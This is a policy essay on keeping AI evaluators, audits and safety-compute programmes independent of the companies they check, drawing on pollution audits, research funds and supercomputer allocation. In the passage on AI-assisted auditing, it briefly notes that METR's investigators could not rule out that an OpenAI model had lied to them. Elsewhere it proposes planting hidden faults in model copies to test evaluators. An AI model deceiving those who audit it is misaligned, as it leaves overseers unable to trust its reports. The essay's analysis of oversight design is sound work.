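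Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator. In a two-year trial of 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities, they moved 233 randomly chosen plants to the new system and left the other 240 on the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
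| Who paid | The plant | A central pool |
| Average fee per audit | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Rechecks | None that affected auditors | Engineering colleges remeasured a random 20% of readings |
| Bonus for accuracy | None | In the second year |
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors often reported readings just below the limit, which were unlikely to attract the regulator's attention. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement came from their incentives rather than from hiring better auditors.

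The plants' pollution then fell by 28%, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Duflo and colleagues reported the fall as 0.21 standard deviations. Water pollution accounted for most of it, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts, while the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. The regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for the worst offenders, so the other plants had less to fear from an honest audit. Better evaluations of AI models may likewise change little unless a bad result has consequences.

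The trial tested the whole package, so it can't show how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor could collect the higher fee and skip the work if nobody rechecked the results, and auditors known for leniency would still attract customers if they weren't assigned at random.

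Gujarat adopted random assignment and set fees in 2015, after a court approved the changes. On-site rechecks were the part of the reform that was best at catching dishonest auditors, but officials had still not introduced them by 2019, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). Officials gave no reason, though 3ie suggests that the cause may have been a shortage of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors. Two other Indian states considered similar schemes but did not adopt them.

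### What could transfer to AI

The central pool and the set fee would be the easiest parts to copy, because they need only a source of money and someone independent to manage it.

Random assignment would be harder in AI because the field has so few qualified evaluators. In the first year of the Gujarat trial, 42 audit firms worked in the sample. Suppose one in five evaluators is lenient. A company that chooses its own evaluator can pick a lenient one every time, while a company assigned one at random has a 20% chance of getting a lenient one. But if just two organisations can do the work, a company can try to stay on good terms with both.

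Assigning individual experts at random and forming them into mixed teams, instead of assigning whole organisations, could get around the shortage. The experts would still need time to learn each company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments of more than a year may be better where an auditor has a lot to learn about a client, as in financial auditing. But longer assignments also give evaluators more time to become friendly with the people they evaluate.

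Rechecking would work for some kinds of evidence. In Gujarat, a second team could return to the same chimney within a couple of weeks and repeat the measurement. A second team of AI evaluators could repeat a test on the same version of a model if the company had kept that version and the records of the first test. They could not remeasure a judgment that a model's overall risk is low, but they could examine the evidence and say whether they agreed.

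A regulator would also have to recheck a larger share of reports than in Gujarat. If 20% are rechecked, an auditor who falsifies ten readings has an 89% chance of having at least one rechecked, while an evaluator who writes two misleading reports has only a 36% chance. Because there are so few important AI evaluations each year, a regulator might need to recheck all of them, which would take up even more of the experts' time.

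Paying evaluators for accuracy requires someone to know the right answer. A regulator could have a separate team train a hidden fault into a copy of a model, then check whether the evaluators find it. Duflo and colleagues cite a similar theoretical proposal, in which the person in charge randomly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. But a planted fault might be easier to find than a natural one, so evaluators could earn their bonuses and still miss real dangers.

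### Two research bodies with industry money

Evaluators check a particular company, while research bodies study broader questions, sometimes for years. Two such bodies accepted large sums from industries whose harms they studied and put scientists in charge of the money.

The first is the Health Effects Institute (HEI), which studies air pollution. In 1977 the US Clean Air Act began requiring vehicle makers to test the health effects of their emissions. The companies and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had a poor relationship, and each side used science to defend its own position. They launched HEI together in 1980 and both fund it.

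The president of the Health Effects Institute (HEI) described its rules in a talk to the National Academies, *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence* (Greenbaum, 2022). The head of the EPA and the main industry sponsors have to agree on HEI's board. The board then appoints two committees of scientists without asking the sponsors. One committee selects research projects by competition, and the other reviews the results, so the people who chose a project don't decide whether it succeeded. HEI publishes all results, favourable or not, with a commentary from the review committee. It takes no position on policy because its board fears people would suspect that later findings were meant to support that position.

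The best evidence of HEI's independence is that it has supported findings that were costly for industry. In the 1990s, industry and members of Congress challenged two large American studies that linked fine particles in the air to early deaths. HEI appointed a team to reanalyse both studies with access to all the data. In 2000 the team largely confirmed the original results, which helped support stricter pollution limits.

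Critics have found other faults. Six years after HEI's launch, GAO's *Air Quality Standards* found that HEI had completed only four of its 49 projects. A regulator that needed an answer quickly would have had to look elsewhere. Sterling, Collett and colleagues (1993), in *Comments on the health effects institute‐asbestos research (HEI‐AR) report*, questioned the methods that an HEI affiliate had used to assess the risk of asbestos in buildings. This scientific dispute is not evidence that sponsors influenced the report.

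The sponsors still help set HEI's priorities through a plan that it renews every five years along with its funding. If the government and the vehicle makers both wanted to avoid a question, HEI might never study it, however carefully its committees handled everything else. The arrangement therefore works best when the sponsors have opposing interests.

The second body, the Gulf of Mexico Research Initiative, had a single sponsor, BP. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, BP promised $500 million over ten years for independent research on the spill and its effects. It first gave some of the money directly to research institutions. The White House then asked it to involve the governors of the Gulf states, and scientists complained that the resulting delay was making them miss the chance to collect fresh evidence. Some also feared that politicians would steer the money to universities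 in their own states.

In 2011 BP reached an agreement with the Gulf of Mexico Alliance, a partnership of the five Gulf states. Each side appointed half of a 20-member board of scientists, chaired by Rita Colwell, a former director of the National Science Foundation. The board chose projects by peer review. Researchers could publish without BP's approval and had to make their data public. Because BP had committed the whole sum in advance, it could not easily punish an unwelcome finding by cutting the next budget, as HEI's sponsors could.

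These rules covered only the research that the board funded. In 2010 BP was also recruiting scientists to help with its legal defence. The *Mobile Press-Register* reported that BP offered them contracts that restricted publication for at least three years. In 2012 BP used a subpoena to obtain more than 3,000 emails from two researchers at the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution who had helped to estimate how much oil had leaked. BP could therefore pay for independent research while restricting or challenging other research on the same spill.

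AI companies could copy either funding arrangement, but money alone would achieve less for AI safety research than it did for pollution research. Scientists with a grant could sample city air or seawater without asking a vehicle maker or BP, whereas a fund for AI safety research would also have to negotiate access to unreleased models and usage records.

### Levies, endowments and disclosure

Wei and colleagues recommend independent funding streams for people who work on AI policy. A levy on AI companies could provide one. At its recent rate of spending, Anthropic alone would pay about $80 million a year under a 0.2% levy on compute and infrastructure spending. That is close to the amount Fist and colleagues want for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

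A company has to pay a levy regardless of what any evaluator's report concludes. Companies would probably pass some of the cost on to customers. A voluntary pool would be easier to start than a compulsory one, but a company could threaten to leave after an unfavorable report.

The pool would create a new opening for capture, because whoever controlled it could influence every evaluator at once, whereas a company that hires its own evaluator influences only that one. Drug companies' fees cover a large part of the cost of the US Food and Drug Administration's reviews, and von Knebel's *Bridging the Expertise Gap* links this dependence to faster approvals but also to more safety withdrawals afterwards. The fees may not have caused the withdrawals, but a regulator that depends on fees has a reason to keep the companies satisfied.

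If the levy is a percentage of spending on compute, the pool shrinks when companies slow down, which would also give its managers a financial reason to oppose a slowdown. Legislators could avoid this by setting a fixed annual sum and dividing it among the companies. They could also copy HEI by giving companies and the government a joint say over the board, then add members whom neither side chooses, in case both want to avoid the same question.

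The pool's managers would still have to decide whom to fund. In Holman and Bruner's simulation, the public agency amplified companies' choices. To avoid this, the managers could ignore company-funded work when judging researchers' output or hand out some of the money by lottery among sound proposals. A lottery would sometimes pass over the best proposal, but nobody could use it to reward friendly researchers.

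An endowment would make an evaluator independent of future donors. At a spending rate of 5% a year, $1 billion would provide $50 million a year indefinitely. The $1 billion is about 1.3% of what Anthropic's planned Public Benefit Fund would be worth at the company's listing valuation. If the donor gave the money outright and the evaluator sold any AI shares, neither would lose any of the gift's value when a report hurt the company.

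Selling the shares early could cost the evaluator a lot if they later rose. Even a diversified endowment would probably hold some AI shares, since funds that track the whole stock market include the biggest technology companies. Excluding them might reduce its returns. The greater danger is that an endowed organisation is accountable to almost nobody. If its first board consists of the donor's friends and chooses its own successors, the board could continue to hold the donor's views even after the donor's money is spent. Fixed terms and outside nominations for board members would reduce this risk.

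Disclosing funding and shareholdings is much cheaper. Readers can then take into account any influence a funder may have had on the findings, though disclosure doesn't remove that influence. Researchers can also compare the results of funded and independent work, as Lundh and colleagues did for medicines. Evaluators and their senior staff would have to report shares, past employment, free computing time and special access to data, and some people would consider this an invasion of privacy.

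Disclosure rules do not ensure that researchers report their conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found several academics who acknowledged technology company funding in a paper but declared no competing interests in the same paper. They also found academics with substantial company funding who edited or reviewed research relevant to their funder. They propose that journals ask about these ties more than once, keep a shared database of them, and retract papers whose authors fail to disclose them. Disclosure rules also create a new risk that people will think disclosing a conflict removes it. A foundation that publishes its AI holdings still has the same financial stake, and its grantees still know which findings would hurt it.

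### Publication rights and legal protection

An evaluator with secure funding may still have to let a company cut material from its report, as METR did at OpenAI. A stronger agreement would give the company a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, to request changes. The company could insist on removing only certain kinds of information, such as details that would help attackers, and an outside referee would settle disputes.

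Companies may show evaluators less if they can't control what becomes public. They could also define security broadly enough to cover embarrassing material, so the referee would need to see the full text and have enough expertise to reject weak excuses. That access and expertise would make the referee another tempting target for capture by companies and governments.

Publication rights also don't help if nobody collects the evidence. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite four Meta employees who alleged that the company's lawyers had advised researchers not to gather sensitive data, including data on children using its virtual reality products. The employees also alleged that Meta had deleted evidence of harm. Meta responded that any such deletions would have been to protect children's privacy. A rule that companies must publish their internal research could make this worse by discouraging them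 from doing research at all. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest that companies could at least be required to disclose which experiments they run, even if they keep the results private.

The timing of an agreement also matters, because a company can run a test privately and invite outsiders to repeat it only if the result is good. Even if the outsiders work honestly and publish in full, the public would never hear about the tests that went badly. Evaluators can partly prevent this by asking for a list of earlier tests and choosing some tests themselves.

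Some outside researchers work without any agreement and need a different kind of protection. X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which had used data it collected from the site to report a rise in hate speech. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2024, but defending a lawsuit is expensive even for the winner. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also report that X told some researchers to delete all their data or pay $42,000 a month.

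A law could protect people who test AI models in good faith by stopping companies from suing them or closing their accounts. It could also limit demands like the one BP made for researchers' private emails. These protections would keep people from being punished for unwelcome findings. But criminals trying to get around a model's safeguards would claim to be researchers, and companies would need some way to tell them from real ones.

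If companies decided who counted as a researcher, they could approve friendly academics and reject critics. Bak-Coleman and colleagues want independent boards, whose members have no competing interests, to control access to sensitive data. Similar boards could approve AI researchers for riskier tests. They would take longer than companies to approve researchers, and universities with experienced lawyers might find the process easier than small groups or individuals would.

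### Jobs after an evaluation

An evaluator who hopes to work for a company may judge it leniently even if the company pays them nothing. A cooling-off period bars the evaluator from taking a job there for a set time. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 has a version of this rule for accounting. An audit firm can't audit a company if one of the company's top executives worked on its audit for the firm during the previous year.

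The evidence on regulators who move to industry is mixed. Von Knebel cites evidence that commissioners who later took industry jobs became more supportive of industry during their last year in office. But some studies have found that companies often prefer to hire regulators who were tougher than average, perhaps because toughness is a sign of competence. An evaluator who hopes for an industry job might therefore have good reason to be strict.

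Rechecks can also be undermined when an evaluator takes a job at a company being evaluated. The accounting firm KPMG hired people from the board that inspects American auditors and obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. KPMG staff revised their records of some of those audits before the inspectors arrived. The firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. AI evaluators who planned unannounced rechecks or hidden faults would hold equally valuable information.

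The main drawback of a cooling-off period is that it makes recruitment harder. Suppose an evaluator earns $200,000 a year and could earn $1 million at an AI company. A one-year ban on joining one would cost that person $800,000, and many people with the right skills would refuse the evaluation job. The evaluator's employer could pay them during the ban, but it would need a larger budget.

If the rule kept out everyone with recent experience at a frontier company, the remaining evaluators might have to rely on company staff to explain how the systems work. Von Knebel calls this information capture. A company could also get around the ban by arranging a job for an evaluator at a consulting firm or nonprofit it funds. A narrower rule would forbid evaluators from discussing jobs with a company while they are examining it, and for perhaps a year afterwards, but let them work for its competitors.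 That would make recruitment easier, though evaluators might still be reluctant to offend an industry with so few employers.

### Audits that the law requires

Illinois will require large frontier AI developers to have annual independent audits starting in 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the law, signed in July 2026, as the first from any state to require such audits.

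If audits are compulsory, a company can't threaten to refuse one to get better terms. But if developers choose and pay their auditors, as companies normally do, they can still look for a lenient one. Gujarat's old audit system was also compulsory, and it produced false reports for years. Limits on how long an audit firm could serve one client did not prevent this, since the next auditor had the same incentives.

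American financial auditing has stronger protections. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act set up a board that decides who may audit public companies, inspects the auditors' work and can fine them. A fee on public companies pays for most of the board's budget. The act also restricts the other services that auditors can sell to their clients, and requires a committee of the company's independent directors to hire the auditor. Congress did not adopt mandatory rotation of audit firms, although Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported it. The company still pays its auditor, and in every market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly.

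Large accounting firms have some reason to be honest because they have reputations to protect. AI auditors may have less to lose if they are new and have few clients. Illinois could follow Gujarat's example by assigning auditors at random and collecting a set fee from each developer. It would first need enough auditors, since a handful of organisations would have to examine every large developer every year.

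An official list of approved auditors would create another opening for capture. Von Knebel describes how the big credit rating agencies lobbied for an official US designation that made it hard for competitors to enter their market, and argues that the resulting oligopoly contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. The first approved AI auditors would likewise profit if the list stayed short. Illinois could reduce this risk by admitting any organisation that passes a practical test, such as finding faults that examiners planted in a model.

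### Government evaluators inside companies

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would rely less on private auditors. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law.

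Under this arrangement, the government would pay the evaluators and the law would give them access, so a company could not get rid of them after an unfavourable report. METR has no such protection at Anthropic. However, the government would have to compete with AI companies for staff, and von Knebel warns that regulators who are short of staff and money come to depend more on the companies they regulate. Evaluators who spend years at one company could also adopt its view of risk. Moving them between companies would help to prevent this, but each move would waste some of what they had learned.

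The government's control over the evaluators would create a new risk of capture. The Commerce Department would have its own staff inside every frontier company, and would know far more about each company's weaknesses than it did when it made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026. An administration could use that knowledge to punish a critic, or tell evaluators to be lenient with a company it favoured. Congress could make this harder by giving senior evaluators fixed terms, letting them be dismissed only for misconduct, and requiring them to send their findings to Congress as well as to the department.

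Private evaluators with independent funding would still be useful under such a law. If they and the government's evaluators had to examine the same model separately and publish their conclusions, a company, or an administration that wanted to protect it, would have to influence both groups to hide a problem. Testing models twice would be expensive and would take up the time of scarce experts, so it would make most sense for the few decisions that are hardest to reverse, such as releasing a model that could help people build biological weapons.

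## Safeguards for deciding who gets compute and for what

It's safer if different people each decide how much compute a company must redirect, who receives it, and who checks its use. A company that made all three decisions could redirect as little as possible, give it to friendly researchers, and certify its own figures. A nonprofit that hopes for free compute also has a conflict of interest, because it has a reason to want a bigger share redirected. An auditor that also picked the recipients would be checking its own choices.

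How much compute to redirect is probably the easiest decision to protect, because legislators can set one percentage for every frontier company. A company could still bribe officials to ignore a breach, but the AI Futures Project expects such bribery to be easier to catch than a biased opinion about risk.

A rule can also slow AI without freeing any chips, for instance by making companies wait before they use a new model for research. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, rate a compute cap as about as good as such a wait or slightly better, and would back whichever is significantly more feasible. A cap has the disadvantage that someone must decide who gets the redirected compute, which a wait avoids. A cap also needs figures that the public can trust.

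### What a sample of 30 projects can reveal

Larsen and Dean want each verified compute allocation disclosure (VCAD) to include a company's descriptions of about 30 projects, chosen at random from outside capability research. Projects would be weighted by compute, so one that used 4% of the compute in that category would have a 4% chance of being picked in each draw. A company would gain nothing by splitting a large mislabelled project into small ones, because the pieces together would be as likely to be picked as the whole.

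Suppose 10% of the category's compute is mislabelled. Each draw then has a 90% chance of missing the mislabelled work. The chance that all 30 draws miss it is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, so the sample has about a 96% chance of including at least one mislabelled project. But the company knows its projects better than the reviewers do and could fool them with a good description. The table also shows the chance of detection if reviewers recognise only half of the mislabelled projects they see.

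| Share of the category mislabelled | Sample includes a mislabelled project | Reviewers recognise at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | 79% |
| 5% | 79% | 53% |
| 2% | 45% | 26% |

Reviewing thirty projects would probably catch serious cheating. In Larsen and Dean's example, research outside the cap gets 11% of the company's compute. If half of that compute were really going to capability research, reviewers who recognised only one mislabelled project in ten would still have a 79% chance of finding at least one among the thirty.

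A small share of mislabelled projects is harder to rule out. If reviewers recognise every mislabelled project and find none among 30, they can be 95% confident only that the mislabelled share is below about 10%. To lower that limit to 2%, they would need to find none among about 149 projects, or about 299 if they recognised only half of the mislabelled ones. If they find one among 30, the true share could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 17%, so it would make more sense for that finding to trigger a larger audit than an automatic fine.

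Regular reports would help reviewers find mislabelled projects. A company that reported every two weeks would describe 390 projects in six months. If 2% of the category were mislabelled and reviewers recognised half of the mislabelled projects they saw, they would have a 98% chance of finding at least one. This assumes that each description gives them an independent chance of detection, but if they missed a long-running project in one report, they would probably miss it again in later ones.

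The auditor should draw the sample after the company has fixed its labels, so that the company can't tidy up the projects it knows will be published. The sample would still miss the hidden chips that Lifland warns about, as well as much of the visible compute, which is outside the sampled category. In Larsen and Dean's example, customers get 51% of compute, so mislabelling a tenth of that would hide 5.1% of the company's compute, compared with 1.1% for a tenth of the other research. A company could hide compute in the customer category by having a supposed customer generate training data and send it back.

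### What a 6% error would mean under a 15% cap

Larsen and Dean estimate a 6% error under stronger auditing, but their summary doesn't say what the 6% is a percentage of. This matters a great deal when the cap is only 15%. The table shows three possible meanings for a company that reports exactly 15%. The delays come from the same simple arithmetic that gave about 13 months for a 15% cap with no error.

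| What the 6% is measured against | True capability share | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| The reported capability share | 15.9% | 12.3 months |
| All compute outside the cap | 20.1% | 10.3 months |
| All the company's compute | 21% | 9.9 months |

If the error is 6% of all compute, the company could do 40% more capability research than the cap allows and shorten the delay by about three months. That would weaken the cap but leave most of its effect. To be sure that actual capability research didn't exceed 15%, a regulator could limit reported capability research to 9%. Honest companies would then lose two-fifths of their allowance because others might cheat. The regulator could give some of it back to companies whose auditors proved that the error was smaller, which would also give companies a reason to let the auditors see more.

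Physical measurements might reduce the error. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of the electric current an AI chip drew while idle, training a model or running one. A detector fitted only to permitted work (idling and running a model) flagged at least 99.9% of the recorded stretches of training, including training disguised in five ways. When the operator hid training by alternating it with permitted work, the detector flagged all 188 episodes, usually within a few seconds.

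The detector also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate, but if each of 100,000 chips produced false alarms that often, inspectors would get more than 11,000 an hour and would need some way to combine the signals. The detector also depends on an honest recording of permitted work. If the operator secretly trained a model while making that recording, the detector could miss later training without giving any sign of a problem.

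A chip's electrical current can show that the chip is training a model, but not why. Safety researchers train models too, and capability researchers run finished models to generate data. A detector that measures current would therefore be most useful for checking compute that a company says it uses to serve customers, and it couldn't replace people who read the project descriptions.

These tools are also not ready to deploy for verifying a treaty, according to David (in Somerville) (2026) in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, so a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that in agreements between rival states, checking only broad totals, such as the split between training and running models, probably won't be enough. A domestic rule is easier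 to enforce, because a government can send in inspectors and protect employees who report cheating. The AI Futures Project thinks that government-backed auditors inside the companies should be enough to enforce one.

Those auditors need to understand frontier research, and many of the people who do have worked for the companies or would like to. The AI Futures Project suggests several kinds of auditor, including a government agency and private organisations that the government certifies, as it does for the societies that inspect ships. AI systems could do some of the reading. An auditor could wipe an AI system's memory after it examined a company's secrets, whereas a person could take what they learned to a job at a competitor. But the auditors would have to be sure that the AI system was not biased towards the company that built it, and METR's investigators could not rule out that the OpenAI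 model they used had lied to them.

### How the Department of Energy shares out its supercomputers

An audit can show that a company gave up the right amount of compute for safety research, but someone still has to choose the projects. The US Department of Energy has long chosen projects for its supercomputers. Nagar and Eaves note that these include Frontier at Oak Ridge, the first exascale machine (one capable of at least 10¹⁸ operations per second). The department divides time on its most powerful machines among three programmes with different rules.

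About 60% of the time usually goes to INCITE, a yearly competition open to researchers from universities, companies and other institutions. Panels of scientists judge the proposals on merit, while staff at the computing centres judge whether each team's software can make good use of the machine. The department awards another share through a separate competition for projects that serve its own mission, such as energy research. The directors of the computing centres hand out the rest, usually 10% to 20%, at their discretion. Much of that goes to teams preparing their software for a larger project.

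Peer review makes favouritism difficult, since a company would have to influence several scientists instead of one official. But it is slow. Researchers who apply to INCITE in early summer normally get computing time the following January. If a cap on capability research gained only about a year, that wait would use up half of it. The delay would do even more harm in Gan's model, where safety research does the most good when companies do it early.

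A director can act much faster. In early 2020, scientists at Oak Ridge used discretionary time to search for drugs against the new coronavirus without waiting for the next competition. But this gives one person a lot of power. If a company with 1.7 million H100-equivalents gave 5% of its compute to a safety programme, the programme would have 85,000. A director who controlled a tenth of that could give away 8,500, more than NAIRR's entire capacity. Short awards would limit the damage from favouritism. The director could start an urgent project for, say, three months and publish the reason, but the project would then have to pass peer review to continue.

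Reserving a share of compute for particular subjects can protect research that reviewers and companies neglect. A safety programme could set aside a fifth of its compute for studying how chatbots affect their users, a subject on which AI companies have published very little. But officials could also reserve compute for military work or a minister's favourite project. Such abuse would be harder if legislators fixed the reserved subjects in advance and the programme chose projects within them by peer review.

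### Lotteries and conflicts of interest

In a partial lottery, reviewers reject the weak proposals, may accept a few outstanding ones, and draw lots among the rest. The Health Research Council of New Zealand and the British Academy have awarded some grants by lottery. Suppose a compute programme gets 100 proposals and has room for 20. Reviewers accept the best ten, reject the weakest 50 and draw ten of the remaining 40, so each proposal in the lottery has a 25% chance.

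Under an ordinary ranking, a reviewer could block a proposal that might embarrass an AI company by taking half a point off its score, if it was near the cut-off. With the lottery, the reviewer would have to lower the score enough to put the proposal in the rejected group, which other reviewers would be more likely to notice. The lottery would also save reviewers from arguing over tiny differences between proposals.

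A lottery would be easy to game if teams could enter as often as they liked. A well-funded group that submitted five sound versions of its proposal would have a 76% chance of winning at least once, so each team should get one entry. A lottery also works badly when a few projects need most of the compute, because one unlucky draw could leave out the only team studying an important problem. It seems best suited to small and medium-sized projects.

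Whoever decides which proposals are sound enough to enter still has influence, so the reviewers need conflict-of-interest rules. But strict rules can exclude too many experts. A programme might have 60 qualified reviewers, 30 of whom have ties to AI companies, with six tied to each of five companies. If it excluded everyone with a tie, it would have 30 reviewers left. If it excluded people only from decisions about the company they have ties to, it would have 54 for a decision about any one of those companies.

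The narrower rule would usually be better for choosing individual projects, where the main danger is that a reviewer protects a particular company. It would not work for choosing the programme's subjects, because all five companies might want to avoid the same subject. Company engineers could still tell the programme whether a project would run on their chips, as long as they advised in writing and had no vote on whether to support it. NAIRR gives its resource providers more influence than that.

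### Publishing the results

The AI Futures Project has a plan to make companies publish their safety research, so that they gain little by disguising capability research as safety work. The plan would need some exceptions. Companies would publish all results and code by default, but could withhold some kinds of code agreed in advance, such as code that reveals a model's design. Researchers could ask auditors to approve other redactions case by case. The auditors would see the complete records and would be told to make sure that any capability advances were published.

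Publishing the research conflicts with security in two ways. Some safety research examines how to get around safeguards or what a model could do for an attacker, and publishing it in full could cause the harm it was meant to prevent. Capability advances would also reach foreign companies, which could reduce the American lead that gives the United States time to slow down. The AI Futures Project's low starting minimum of about 5% would limit the second problem, because the group chose it to be acceptable even if companies effectively spent all of it on capability research.

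*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a meeting where more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed how outsiders could get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to a model or the machines it runs on. The methods they discussed include zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. Such a proof might show that a company ran a certain program on a certain model, but not that the program was a good safety test, so researchers would still need to publish enough for others to judge their methods.

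### Outside researchers or the company's own staff

A company could also give its redirected compute to outside researchers. They would be freer to study subjects the company would rather avoid and would have less reason to disguise capability research as safety work. But they don't know the company's systems as well as its staff do, and many important experiments require access to its unreleased models.

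Researchers might also struggle to use so much compute. At full use, 85,000 H100-equivalents would provide about 745 million GPU-hours a year. Researchers had requested nearly 100 million from NAIRR by its first annual meeting. They would surely ask for more if more were available, but they would need engineers and data to use it well. Davies and Vipra recommend that public compute programmes provide such resources alongside the chips, so that a wider range of organisations can benefit. Otherwise, most of the compute might go to the few groups that already have plenty of engineers, many of which have close ties to AI companies.

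Dividing the compute between the company's staff and outsiders seems most sensible. Staff could use most of it at first, while a smaller pool for outsiders grew as they became able to use more. An independent body should choose the projects in the pool, because a company that chose the recipients could reward friendly nonprofits and threaten to give critics nothing the following year. The law should also fix how much the company contributes, so that the company can't shrink the pool after an unwelcome result.

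Even with these protections, outsiders who work on a company's machines still partly depend on it. The company could see what they were running, give them its oldest chips, or blame delays on maintenance. They would be more independent on machines owned by a public body, but they would then need the company's permission to copy its models there.

### California's plan for a public cloud

California has a plan for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, to support AI research that benefits the public. It would be set up within the University of California if possible. The UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the cluster, traces the idea to SB 1047, a bill to regulate frontier AI that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which kept the CalCompute plan. The law calls for a "fully owned and hosted cloud platform" and for staff to run it and train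 its users.

CalCompute has no machines so far. The law creates only a 14-member consortium to design it, and that provision takes effect only once the legislature provides money. The UC CalCompute Coalition was still campaigning for the money in May 2026. The consortium's report is due on January 1, 2027, so members who started work in the summer would have had about six months to write it.

The secretary of California's Government Operations Agency, who answers to the governor, would appoint eight of the 14 members: four from universities and national laboratories, and four experts in technology and AI. The speaker of the Assembly would appoint three representatives of labour organisations, and a Senate committee would appoint three people from groups such as ethicists and consumer advocates. The section of the law that creates the consortium reserves no seats for AI companies, but it doesn't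 stop the secretary from choosing their employees as the technology experts. California's general conflict-of-interest rules may apply to those appointments.

This is a reasonable mixture for planning a public service, but the governor's side has a majority. The consortium must recommend how to govern the CalCompute cluster and choose its users and projects, but it dissolves when it delivers its report and won't run the cluster itself. The legislature would then have to decide these questions, so the most important protections against capture are still missing.

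The members would also be unpaid, which gives influence to anyone who offers to do the work for them. The funding request *calcompute framework report research funding* already asks for donations so that the group behind it can write the report itself. That group wants a public alternative to private AI and made its offer openly, but a company could offer the same help. The consortium could protect itself by publishing who drafted each part and who paid them.

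If the University of California hosts CalCompute, it may accept private donations for the project, which could make CalCompute dependent on companies, as NAIRR is. The consortium's report must describe any proposed partnerships with companies, so legislators could at least examine them before approving the money. Public ownership would still give California more control than NAIRR has over donated cloud time, because a donor can't take back a machine that the state owns.

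### An international laboratory modelled on CERN

A state-owned cluster offers little protection against capture by the government that owns it. Some people have therefore proposed an international AI laboratory modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho of Google DeepMind and others, discusses an "AI Safety Project" that would give leading researchers large amounts of compute and access to advanced models. The paper also warns that the project might draw safety researchers away from the companies that build those models.

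CERN's member states fund it roughly in proportion to their national income, but each has one vote on the council that governs it. The council takes most decisions by simple majority, though some important ones require a two-thirds majority or unanimity. CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires it to make its results generally available.

Equal votes would be harder to accept in an AI laboratory if one country supplied most of the compute. Suppose the laboratory has 20 members and the United States provides 60% of the chips. With equal votes, the United States would have one vote in 20, and other countries could decide how to use the chips it provided. If votes matched contributions, it could win every simple-majority vote alone. A compromise would be to require support from most members and from members that together supply most of the compute. The United States could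 then block a decision but not impose one. However, it could block research that embarrassed its own companies, so it would be safer to have a scientific committee choose individual projects.

The country that hosts the machines would have power beyond its vote, because it controls the electricity supply, the visas and the police. An order like the one that barred Anthropic's foreign employees from two of its models in June 2026 could lock most of an international laboratory's staff out of their own experiments. CERN has agreements with its host countries, Switzerland and France, that protect it from this kind of interference. But particle physics has little immediate military value, so neither country has had much reason to break them. A government might break such an agreement if it thought an AI model could decide a war.

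Even CERN ended its cooperation with Russia in 2024 over the invasion of Ukraine, a decision that affected hundreds of scientists. An AI laboratory that included both the United States and China would face much more political pressure, but one without China could do little to slow an AI race between the two countries.

The laboratory could put its machines in several countries so that no single host could shut it down. This would work better for safety research made up of many separate experiments than for training one huge model, which is easier when the chips are close together. But researchers would then need copies of the most advanced models in each country, and every host government would have a chance to steal them. If the laboratory kept the models in one country to protect them, that host would again have power over everyone else's research.
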